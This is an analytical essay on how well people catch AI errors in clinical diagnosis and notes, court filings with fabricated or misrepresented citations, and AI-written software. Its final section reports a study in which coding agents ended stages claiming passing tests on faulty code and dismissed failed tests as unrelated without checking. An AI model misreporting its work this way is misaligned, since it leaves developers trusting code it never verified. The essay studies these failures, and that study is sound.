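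The doctors made the AI system's mistake on their own more than a third of the time. A reviewer has little chance of catching such a shared error, because they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Displaying the AI's suggestion increased how often doctors made its mistake by 17 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. The assistant also helped, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent.

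An unmarked image can also mislead readers. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system had failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. The same readers judged the same cases both ways, so the study isolates the effect of the AI system better than Dratsch's comparison does. But the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

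Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such results "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the usual remedies, training and changes of procedure, do not address all of them. For example, a reader who spends extra time on the spots the machine marked may have less time for the rest of the image, without having decided to trust the machine.

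The effect also does not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about as much with either label.

The form of the answer seems to matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and unedited output from the language model GPT-4, including its mistakes. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis repeated it 25 to 31 per cent of the time when it was wrong, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Those who saw a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses gave the top one 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

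This is surprising, because seeing a list of alternatives should make radiologists more likely to reconsider. Part of the gap may come from the cases. The model's mistakes differed between formats, and the list may have been wrong on cases that radiologists would have found hard anyway. Radiologists who saw a third format, which set out the model's reasoning step by step, were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find errors. But these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, so their advantage probably came from making better use of correct ones.

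### Trained physicians and cited sources

Experiments with physicians suggest that it is not enough to teach professionals about AI errors or to have the AI system cite its sources, which are two common proposals for better reviewing.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice.

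Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave an average score of 84.9 per cent to physicians who received only sound advice and 73.3 per cent to those who received altered advice on some cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The loss on the altered cases was probably larger, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. Sánchez notes that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it.

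The trial does not show that the drop in scores was particular to AI, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. Gaube's result suggests that such a group would have done just as badly. AI is still a greater concern in practice, because it can offer an opinion on every case, and few doctors have a colleague who does that.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), shows the effect of sources most clearly. The researchers built CORA, an AI assistant that answers questions using passages from guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and then kept or changed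 their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

This average combines two behaviours, which the researchers measured separately. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally both would be 100 per cent. Physicians who accepted everything would score 100 per cent on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance. The actual figures were 64.3 per cent for AI reliance and 64.6 per cent for self-reliance, so the physicians did distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, though imperfectly.

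The published counts can be combined into a fuller picture of all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of these correctly by themselves (52 per cent), but only 31 of their final answers were right (34 per cent). In the 44 decisions where the physicians had also been wrong by themselves, none of their final answers was right. They did better unaided on the questions CORA got right, scoring 73 per cent. Hard questions tended to be hard for both, so the physicians were less able to answer by themselves when CORA was wrong and they most needed to.

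Most of the physicians' right answers that were lost when CORA was wrong were lost when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one passage supported the wrong one, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Apparent support helped when CORA was right and the physician was wrong, raising the share who switched from 17 of 50 to 93 of 121.

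The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting passage, and on 65.8 per cent of the other questions. Wrong answers that appear to have a supporting passage are therefore hard to reject. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question.

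The figures on resisting wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citation quality at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found support because they already leaned towards accepting it. But everyone had to examine every passage before going on, which is more checking than most people do.

### Checking AI-drafted notes and messages

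Most of the text that AI writes in medicine is more routine than a diagnosis. Ambient AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician checks and signs.

The number of errors found depends heavily on how they are defined and counted. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial scribes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and clinicians judged samples of the results. Changing only the review instructions moved the share of suspected errors that survived from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. Lower figures are often shares of sentences rather than notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, in which 1.47 per cent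 contained a hallucination. At that rate, if each note has 30 sentences and hallucinations fall at random, about 36 per cent of notes would contain at least one.

The detection rate is therefore uncertain too. If clinicians corrected errors in 20 of every 100 notes, they would have caught the problem in 71 per cent of faulty notes by the most lenient standard and 21 per cent by the strictest.

Studies of AI scribes in daily use seldom calculate how many errors clinicians catch. *From authoring to editing* points out that they measure documentation time and the burden on staff instead. They do record edits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, clinicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words in 960 notes and signed 14.9 per cent of the notes unchanged. An unedited note may have needed no correction, so the second figure does not count missed errors.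 The variation between physicians is more informative, because their averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of words changed, which is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

Clinicians notice some errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 per cent of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that had never come up in the consultation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and changed style much less often. Unlike the dermatologists, these clinicians were in the room, so while their memory of the consultation is fresh, they can partly check the note against it, independently of the AI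 system.

An audit of 50 AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one outright invention, a draft recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also contained six omissions. When the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the item missing from the draft in 21 of 36 notes. The auditors took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It also means that a reviewer would often not have noticed their absence.

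A randomised trial in Kyoto gives a better idea of what review adds. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians in an eye department wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing an AI draft. Graders who did not know how each document was produced gave summaries an average of 6.0 out of 10 for unedited drafts, 7.8 for edited drafts and 6.9 for those written from scratch. For referrals, the scores were 5.3, 8.0 and 6.8. Editing clearly improved both kinds of draft, and edited referrals were also clearly better than those written from scratch. Working from a draft saved no significant amount of time, so the physicians do not seem to have skimmed. But the quality scores cover much more than errors, and only one grader assessed each case.

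Human review works best on errors that look wrong. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which prompts the reviewer to look more closely. The paper also notes that omissions are particularly hard to identify.

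A clinician checking a drafted message to a patient has to judge the advice as well as the facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared drafts that clinicians used in their replies with drafts that they did not. The researchers expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors of reasoning, and they did find relatively more subtle errors in the drafts that clinicians used. Some of these drafts did not tell a patient to seek more urgent care, and others did not explain which symptoms should prompt another call or left out other possible diagnoses. To notice such an omission, a busy clinician has to think beyond the patient's question and run through a mental checklist without any prompt on the screen.

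### Experiments and everyday detection

These experimental detection rates don't transfer directly to a hospital, first because the experiments contain more errors than ordinary practice does. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases, and half of Qazi's physicians saw them in three of six cases, while CORA was wrong in one decision in eight. If people become less vigilant as errors become rarer, they will catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

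Other differences, however, may make experiments understate how often reviewers notice errors. An experimental reading has no consequences for a patient, so participants may take less care than they would in a clinic. A doctor in practice can also examine the patient again, compare an old scan or ask a colleague, and may have days to develop doubts. Results depend too on which errors researchers plant, because reviewers catch glaring mistakes more easily than plausible ones. Spitzer's and Chanda's studies avoid this problem because the AI systems made the mistakes, but both used written cases.

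Asking people to look for errors also changes the task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists proofread 200 reports seeded with common errors, such as omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3 per cent of the errors, and less senior ones 80.0 per cent. Many of these errors are easier to recognise than a wrong BI-RADS grade. The radiologists also knew the reports contained errors and had nothing else to do but find them, like the participants in Parasuraman's experiment who only had to monitor. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how many errors someone would notice when reading an AI draft in order to send it.

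### How missed errors come to light

Some errors that get past the reviewer reach a second reader. Many hospitals have a senior radiologist check reports, but *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 per cent of subtle, clinically important errors. It also reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. Agreement between the two readers also proves little if both saw the same AI suggestion before forming a view. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot detected no error when it had no independent position to compare.

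Other errors emerge through patients' outcomes. In breast screening, the outcome to watch is interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. AI-supported screening also detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

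These results are much better than the eye-tracking study would suggest, but the two are compatible. Suppose an AI system marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, readers would find about 4 of those 10 instead of 7. If the marks help them find four more of the other 90, they still find more cancers in total. A programme can therefore become safer overall while its readers become worse at catching the AI system's misses.

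Only a large comparison can show how many errors go unnoticed. A radiologist may never find out which of the mammograms read as normal last year came from women with cancer. The same problem hid the weaknesses of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population.

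Patients are the remaining check. Someone who reads their record may spot an allergy they have never had, but few patients can tell that a diagnosis is wrong before the treatment fails. By September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites. A claim depends on the patient suspecting a mistake, and by then the harm has usually happened.

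## Legal filings: errors found by opponents and judges

A court filing has more hostile readers than a hospital note. The other side's lawyers look for weaknesses in it, a judge compares the two sides' arguments, and anyone can look up most of what it cites. If people catch silent failures anywhere without an alarm, they should catch them here. Judges who find a false citation tend to make the lawyer explain in writing how it got through, so court orders describe in unusual detail how reviews fail.

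### Three kinds of false citation

American lawyers support statements about the law by citing earlier decisions. AI tools get these citations wrong in three main ways, listed here from easiest to hardest to catch.

| Error | Check | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation in a legal database | A search, or several if the first finds nothing |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Open the decision and search for the words | Access to the full text and a few minutes |
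| The case is real but does not support the claim | Read the decision and compare it with the claim | Careful reading and legal judgement |

The best-known invented cases appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Searching a legal database is a good way to catch this error, but the case briefly made the databases themselves less reliable. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the judge attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion, and the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed the text within days.

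Looking up a citation in a database won't expose an invented quotation if the cited case is real. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from a real filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted a sentence calling the duty to supervise "nondelegable". The sentence is not in the decision, but it resembles principles that the *Zubulake* rulings do discuss, so a lawyer who knows the field well would find nothing odd in it.

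Misrepresented cases are the hardest to catch because two decisions can discuss the same doctrine in the same vocabulary but support different claims. Automatic citation checkers also have trouble catching them. These errors are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of 2,203 matters in a public list of court cases involving AI errors included a real authority that did not support the claim. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

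### From the AI tool to the signature

The most widely cited error rates for legal research tools come from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. They tested commercial products that retrieve real legal documents before answering, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the products still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. The tested versions are now old. Newer measurements concern general language models, so they do not show whether the legal products have improved.

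Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from about 25 per cent with early models to 1.23 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. These rates exclude invented quotations and misrepresented cases. They are not comparable with the rates reported by Magesh and colleagues, who counted faulty answers rather than faulty citations.

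The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The earliest models mostly cited landmark decisions, and a lawyer might know those well enough to notice a mistake.

Demir's experiment suggests one way that misrepresentation arises. Six language models, mostly their companies' cheaper ones, read passages from court opinions and picked which of several holdings (the legal points a case decided) belonged to the cited case. Demir had removed the correct holding from 1,670 items, so the right answer was "none of these", but the models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of them. A model drafting a brief may likewise offer the closest available case when no case supports the point.

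The drafting lawyer can check citations with less disruption than anyone later in the process, because nobody has yet relied on the text. At ten minutes a citation, checking a brief with 30 citations still takes five hours, which may be much of the time the AI system saved. Access to legal databases also costs money. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one lawyer who takes on public defence work said a Westlaw subscription was unaffordable.

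Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed suspected AI errors. Ninety per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the profession, so this figure alone does not show that their lawyers are more careless. The tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three, so lawyers who paid for a specialist product still needed to check its output.

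The lawyer who signs a filing has a separate duty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The signature certifies that, to the best of the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in existing law. The signer cannot delegate this duty, but someone else often does the reading. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania traced how three people each failed to do that reading.

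A New York firm had three business days to write a motion to dismiss a trademark claim. A recent law graduate there did the research with two Lexis AI tools, and the senior lawyer asked her to "double confirm" every citation. The senior lawyer then signed the motion without checking the cases. A Pennsylvania lawyer, whose role as local counsel was to vouch for the out-of-state firm, also signed without reading them. The motion contained at least eight faulty citations, including inaccurate quotations and cases that did not support the points they were cited for.

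If two people signed a filing, and each independently had a 60 per cent chance of catching a faulty citation, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. But when each assumes that somebody else has read the case, the second signature adds nothing.

### What opposing counsel catches

Opposing lawyers are the first readers of a filing who have a motive to find errors in it, and they took no part in drafting it. They also have to research the same legal question to respond. But they may be able to write a winning reply without opening every case the filing cites.

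In *Lifetime Well*, the judge's staff found the eight faulty citations first. The judge then held back his order to see whether the plaintiff's lawyers would also file false citations. Their reply contained none, and it pointed out one quotation that did not exist. They may have noticed more than they mentioned, but they warned the court about only one of the eight problems.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal found the errors itself. A California lawyer had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his appeal briefs, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). In September 2025 the court fined him $10,000 and referred him to the State Bar (McGuireWoods, *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*, 2025). A court can award the winning side its legal costs when an appeal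 is frivolous, but this one refused, partly because the winning lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's own order.

LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) describes this as possibly the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's fake citations. The refusal does not create such a duty, but it gives opponents a financial reason to look. Lawyers who find errors can recover substantial sums. An Illinois court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In February 2026, a federal court in California awarded $25,000 for answering an error-ridden motion, according to Sawicki's *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors*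 (2026).

This incentive works only if the opponent can check. Many people in court represent themselves, without a commercial database or training in reading decisions, and a false account of a case may well persuade them.

### The judge and the appeal

Judges and their clerks have full access to legal databases and can check citations, but doing so takes time from other cases. One Texas judge, quoted by Bloomberg Government, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". After finding an error, the court must order an explanation, perhaps hold a hearing, and decide on a sanction. A New York magistrate judge complained of having to survey the law on AI misconduct when the original question was a routine matter of procedure.

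An error that the judge also misses can become part of a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two decisions that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, a common practice in American trial courts, and the wife exposed the fake cases on appeal. Cheong and colleagues report that, by April 2026, the public list of AI errors included 16 judges.

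An appeal brings new judges and new briefs, but it takes months, adds legal fees, and happens only if a party appeals. The new briefs can also contain false citations. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who filed it called them citation or formatting errors, and later admitted "a serious error" in a reply that contained more fictitious cases. The appeal papers included 23 fake citations in all.

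Nobody seems to know how often opponents find the errors and how often judges do. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel often point out false citations and that judges sometimes discover them, but gives no numbers. The public list records who used the AI tool, the kind of error and what the court did, but has no column for who found it. The cases discussed here are too few and too selected to provide an estimate.

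### A lawyer who knew about the error

Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware received a very clear warning. According to Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the defendants' lawyers told the court that his brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day he admitted that he had used an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief.

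The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. When the defendants pointed this out, the lawyer replied that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have raised it with him first. Vice Chancellor Will wrote that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a court.

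According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he had used. The firm required experienced lawyers to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations and did not recheck their work. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards. His clients had won the underlying dispute in February.

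In the terms used for the tank, he had a trigger and presumably the skill, but he did not take over. Taking over would have meant opening each decision and writing a new account of it. Instead, he kept the AI system's text and edited the feature his opponents had flagged. The equivalent of the tank's high-high alarm rule for a brief would be to treat every AI-drafted statement as unverified once one is found to be false.

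The lawyers in *Lifetime Well* also missed a warning sign. On the day their opponents pointed out the nonexistent quotation, the firm caught the same graduate using AI without disclosure in two other cases. The senior lawyer later swore that the firm "did not put the pieces together" until the judge demanded an explanation. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for an American campaign group who had been caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that cited more.

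### What a list of caught errors can show

Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the public list, the AI Hallucination Cases database. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Demir's October 2026 count was 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

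Like the AI incident databases, the list omits errors that nobody discovered. It also omits errors that no court wrote about and errors in decisions that neither Charlotin nor a contributor found. If the list includes a share *d* of all filings with false citations, the total is 2,334/*d*, which is about 4,700 if *d* is one half and about 117,000 if it is 2 per cent. The list gives no evidence of which is closer.

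In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's own citation checker found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. Charlotin's list includes the case only because the decision mentioned AI use, so a brief with the same errors would be missing from the list if it had raised no suspicion.

Some writers nevertheless treat the list of documented cases as an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. The 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 exclude every error that went unnoticed. A better denominator would be the number of filings written with AI, but that is also hard to find. Stanford HAI's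 *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, but a detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Langham (2026) counts 37 American instances in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. Lawyers were using AI more, but Charlotin also started the database only in April 2025, and courts and opponents had learned what to look for. Worldwide, the count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible because the measurements by Liu and colleagues stop at the end of 2025, before this decline. But the count would also fall if invented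 cases were replaced by misrepresented ones, which fewer readers notice, or if judges stopped writing about errors that no longer surprised them.

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The list supports this only for errors that courts have caught and described. UNC Law Library's reviewer found it chilling that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

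### What verification rules can do

A rule that lawyers must check every citation has a large advantage over the reviews described so far because it applies even when nobody suspects an error. It therefore covers plausible citations as well as odd ones. In *Noland*, the court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified, whatever its source.

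Rule 11 already implies much of this, and institutions are adding more specific requirements. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, some requiring disclosure and others banning AI-generated filings, according to Cheong and colleagues. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings, Demir notes, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate.

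A rule's wording affects which errors it covers. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and is cited correctly without learning what the court decided. The Texas proposal explicitly mentions holdings, so it clearly covers a lawyer who removes the quotation marks but keeps the false account of the decision. It also requires the most work, because someone has to read the decisions.

All these rules depend on people doing the check, and a skipped check is itself a silent failure, because a brief looks the same whether its author read all 30 cases or none. The court finds out only if a citation is false and somebody notices, so enforcement still relies on the opponents and judges whom the rules were supposed to relieve. A signed statement adds little if the signer is wrong about having checked. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 Delaware case, a man representing himself wrongly insisted that he had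 confirmed all his citations, according to Morris James (2025).

Penalties may not be enough to change this. Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer five hours at $300 an hour, or $1,500, and a false citation brings a $2,500 fine. Checking then saves money only if the chance of filing a false citation and being caught is above 60 per cent. The risks of a damaged reputation and professional discipline make the case for checking considerably stronger, but many of the lawyers in these cases seem to have been short of time and too trusting, rather than to have weighed the risks. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that, despite news stories, training courses and appeals from judges, the problem "shows no sign of abating".

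*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes making it more rewarding to detect hallucinated law. Under the present federal rule, a lawyer who receives an opponent's motion for sanctions has 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing before the motion can go to the judge. The proposal would remove this protection for hallucinated law and give judges more freedom to compensate the other side.

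Another approach is to make a missing check visible before filing. After *Lifetime Well*, the Pennsylvania lawyer agreed with the New York firm that it would send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a list of the authorities cited and a copy of each. A nonexistent case would then show up as a missing document, and he would have time to read the others. In a similar Delaware case that Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, local counsel said he had received the faulty brief at the last minute. Having copies of the decisions does not ensure that the lawyer reads them, but he no longer has to look for them, and a missing copy stops the filing even if nobody suspected an error.

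## Software: tests as a partial alarm

Software is the strongest counterexample to the claim that knowledge work has no alarms. Compilers, tests and monitoring systems automatically flag faulty code, even when no one suspects a problem. A programmer who leaves out a bracket gets an error message within seconds, while a lawyer who files a brief with a false citation may not learn of the error for months. The value of software's alarms depends on which errors they can detect.

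### What each check can detect

| Check | Raises an alarm when | Stays quiet when |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run | The code breaks the grammar of the language or uses a name that does not exist | The code is well formed but does the wrong thing |
| Type checker, which compares kinds of data | One part of the program supplies text where another needs a date | The function gets two dates and returns the wrong number |
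| Tests, which run the code on chosen inputs | The output differs from the expected output | No test covers the case, or the expected output is wrong |
| Security scanner | The code contains a pattern known to be dangerous | The danger lies in a missing rule, or in a pattern the scanner does not cover |
| Production monitoring, which watches the program in use | Crashes, delays or error counts pass a limit | The program promptly returns wrong answers |

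Compilers and type checkers cover every line and work without anyone having to know the right answer. But they check only the form of the code, and language models have largely stopped making errors of form. Production monitoring is the closest equivalent to the alarms on the tank, but a fast, stable program can still calculate the wrong rent.

Only tests compare the program's output with a correct value, and someone has to choose the inputs and supply that value. A formal proof can cover every input, but someone still has to state correctly what the program should do.

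### A wrong function that passes its tests

Suppose a letting company gives tenants five working days to answer a notice, and its contracts say that the day the notice arrives does not count. A developer asks an AI system for a function that counts the working days between the notice and the reply. The system takes "between" to include both dates and writes this Python code, which ignores public holidays to keep the example short:

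```python
def working_days(notice: date, reply: date) -> int:
    count = 0
    day = notice
    while day <= reply:
        if day.weekday() < 5:        # Monday to Friday
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

It also writes two tests:

```python
# Monday 2 March to Friday 6 March
assert working_days(date(2026, 3, 2), date(2026, 3, 6)) == 5
# Friday 6 March to Monday 9 March
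assert working_days(date(2026, 3, 6), date(2026, 3, 9)) == 2
```

Both tests pass, although the right answers under the contract are 4 and 1. If a notice arrives on Monday 2 March and the tenant replies on Monday 9 March, the reply comes on the fifth working day and is on time. But the function returns 6, so the company's program rejects the reply as late.

None of the checks in the table would detect this error. The code is valid, the function takes two dates and returns a whole number, and it never crashes. The partial oracles suggested earlier for such a function do not help either, because the count never exceeds the total number of days, and the counts for January and February still add up to the count for both months. Only someone who already understood the contract would think of the rule that exposes the error, which is that the count from Monday to Wednesday plus the count from Wednesday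 to Friday should equal the count from Monday to Friday. This function gives 3 for each part but 5 for the whole, because adding the parts counts Wednesday twice.

The tests compare the code with expected values that come from the same misreading, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s position check compared two things from one faulty source. A developer who had worked out the expected values from the contract before seeing the code would probably have written 4, and the first test would have failed.

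### Tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write both the program and its tests. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how well ten agents noticed their own mistakes while building 73 features, each in two to ten stages taken from the history of a real software project. An agent received the requirements for one stage at a time and could run any tests it liked. The researchers then ran hidden tests, validated against the original developers' code, but never told the agent the results. The agent built the next stage on whatever code it had left.

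The agents passed the first stage 62.7 per cent of the time, but the complete feature worked at the end only 28.5 per cent of the time. Even the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6 to 49.3 per cent. Most later failures involved a defect left over from an earlier stage. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. AI judges classified the stages from the agents' logs, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of the 60 stages sampled. Agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Their main weakness was therefore failing to detect errors, though the errors they noticed may also have been easier to repair.

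Nearly three-quarters of all stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. When Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the code passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 52.9 per cent of the time if the agent's last test run had passed, and 47.9 per cent if it had failed. The published totals imply that the last test run failed in about 201 of the 1,304 stages where the code was wrong and 166 of the 1,326 where it was right. As an alarm, the agents' tests were therefore nearly worthless, with a detection rate of 15 per cent and a false alarm rate of 13 per cent.

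These figures cover only the last test run. Agents also test while they work and fix some of what fails, so testing probably improves their code more than the final result suggests. But a developer who receives finished code with a note that all tests pass sees only the final result.

The agents also tended to dismiss failed tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or older than them. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the dismissals were right, since nearly half of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

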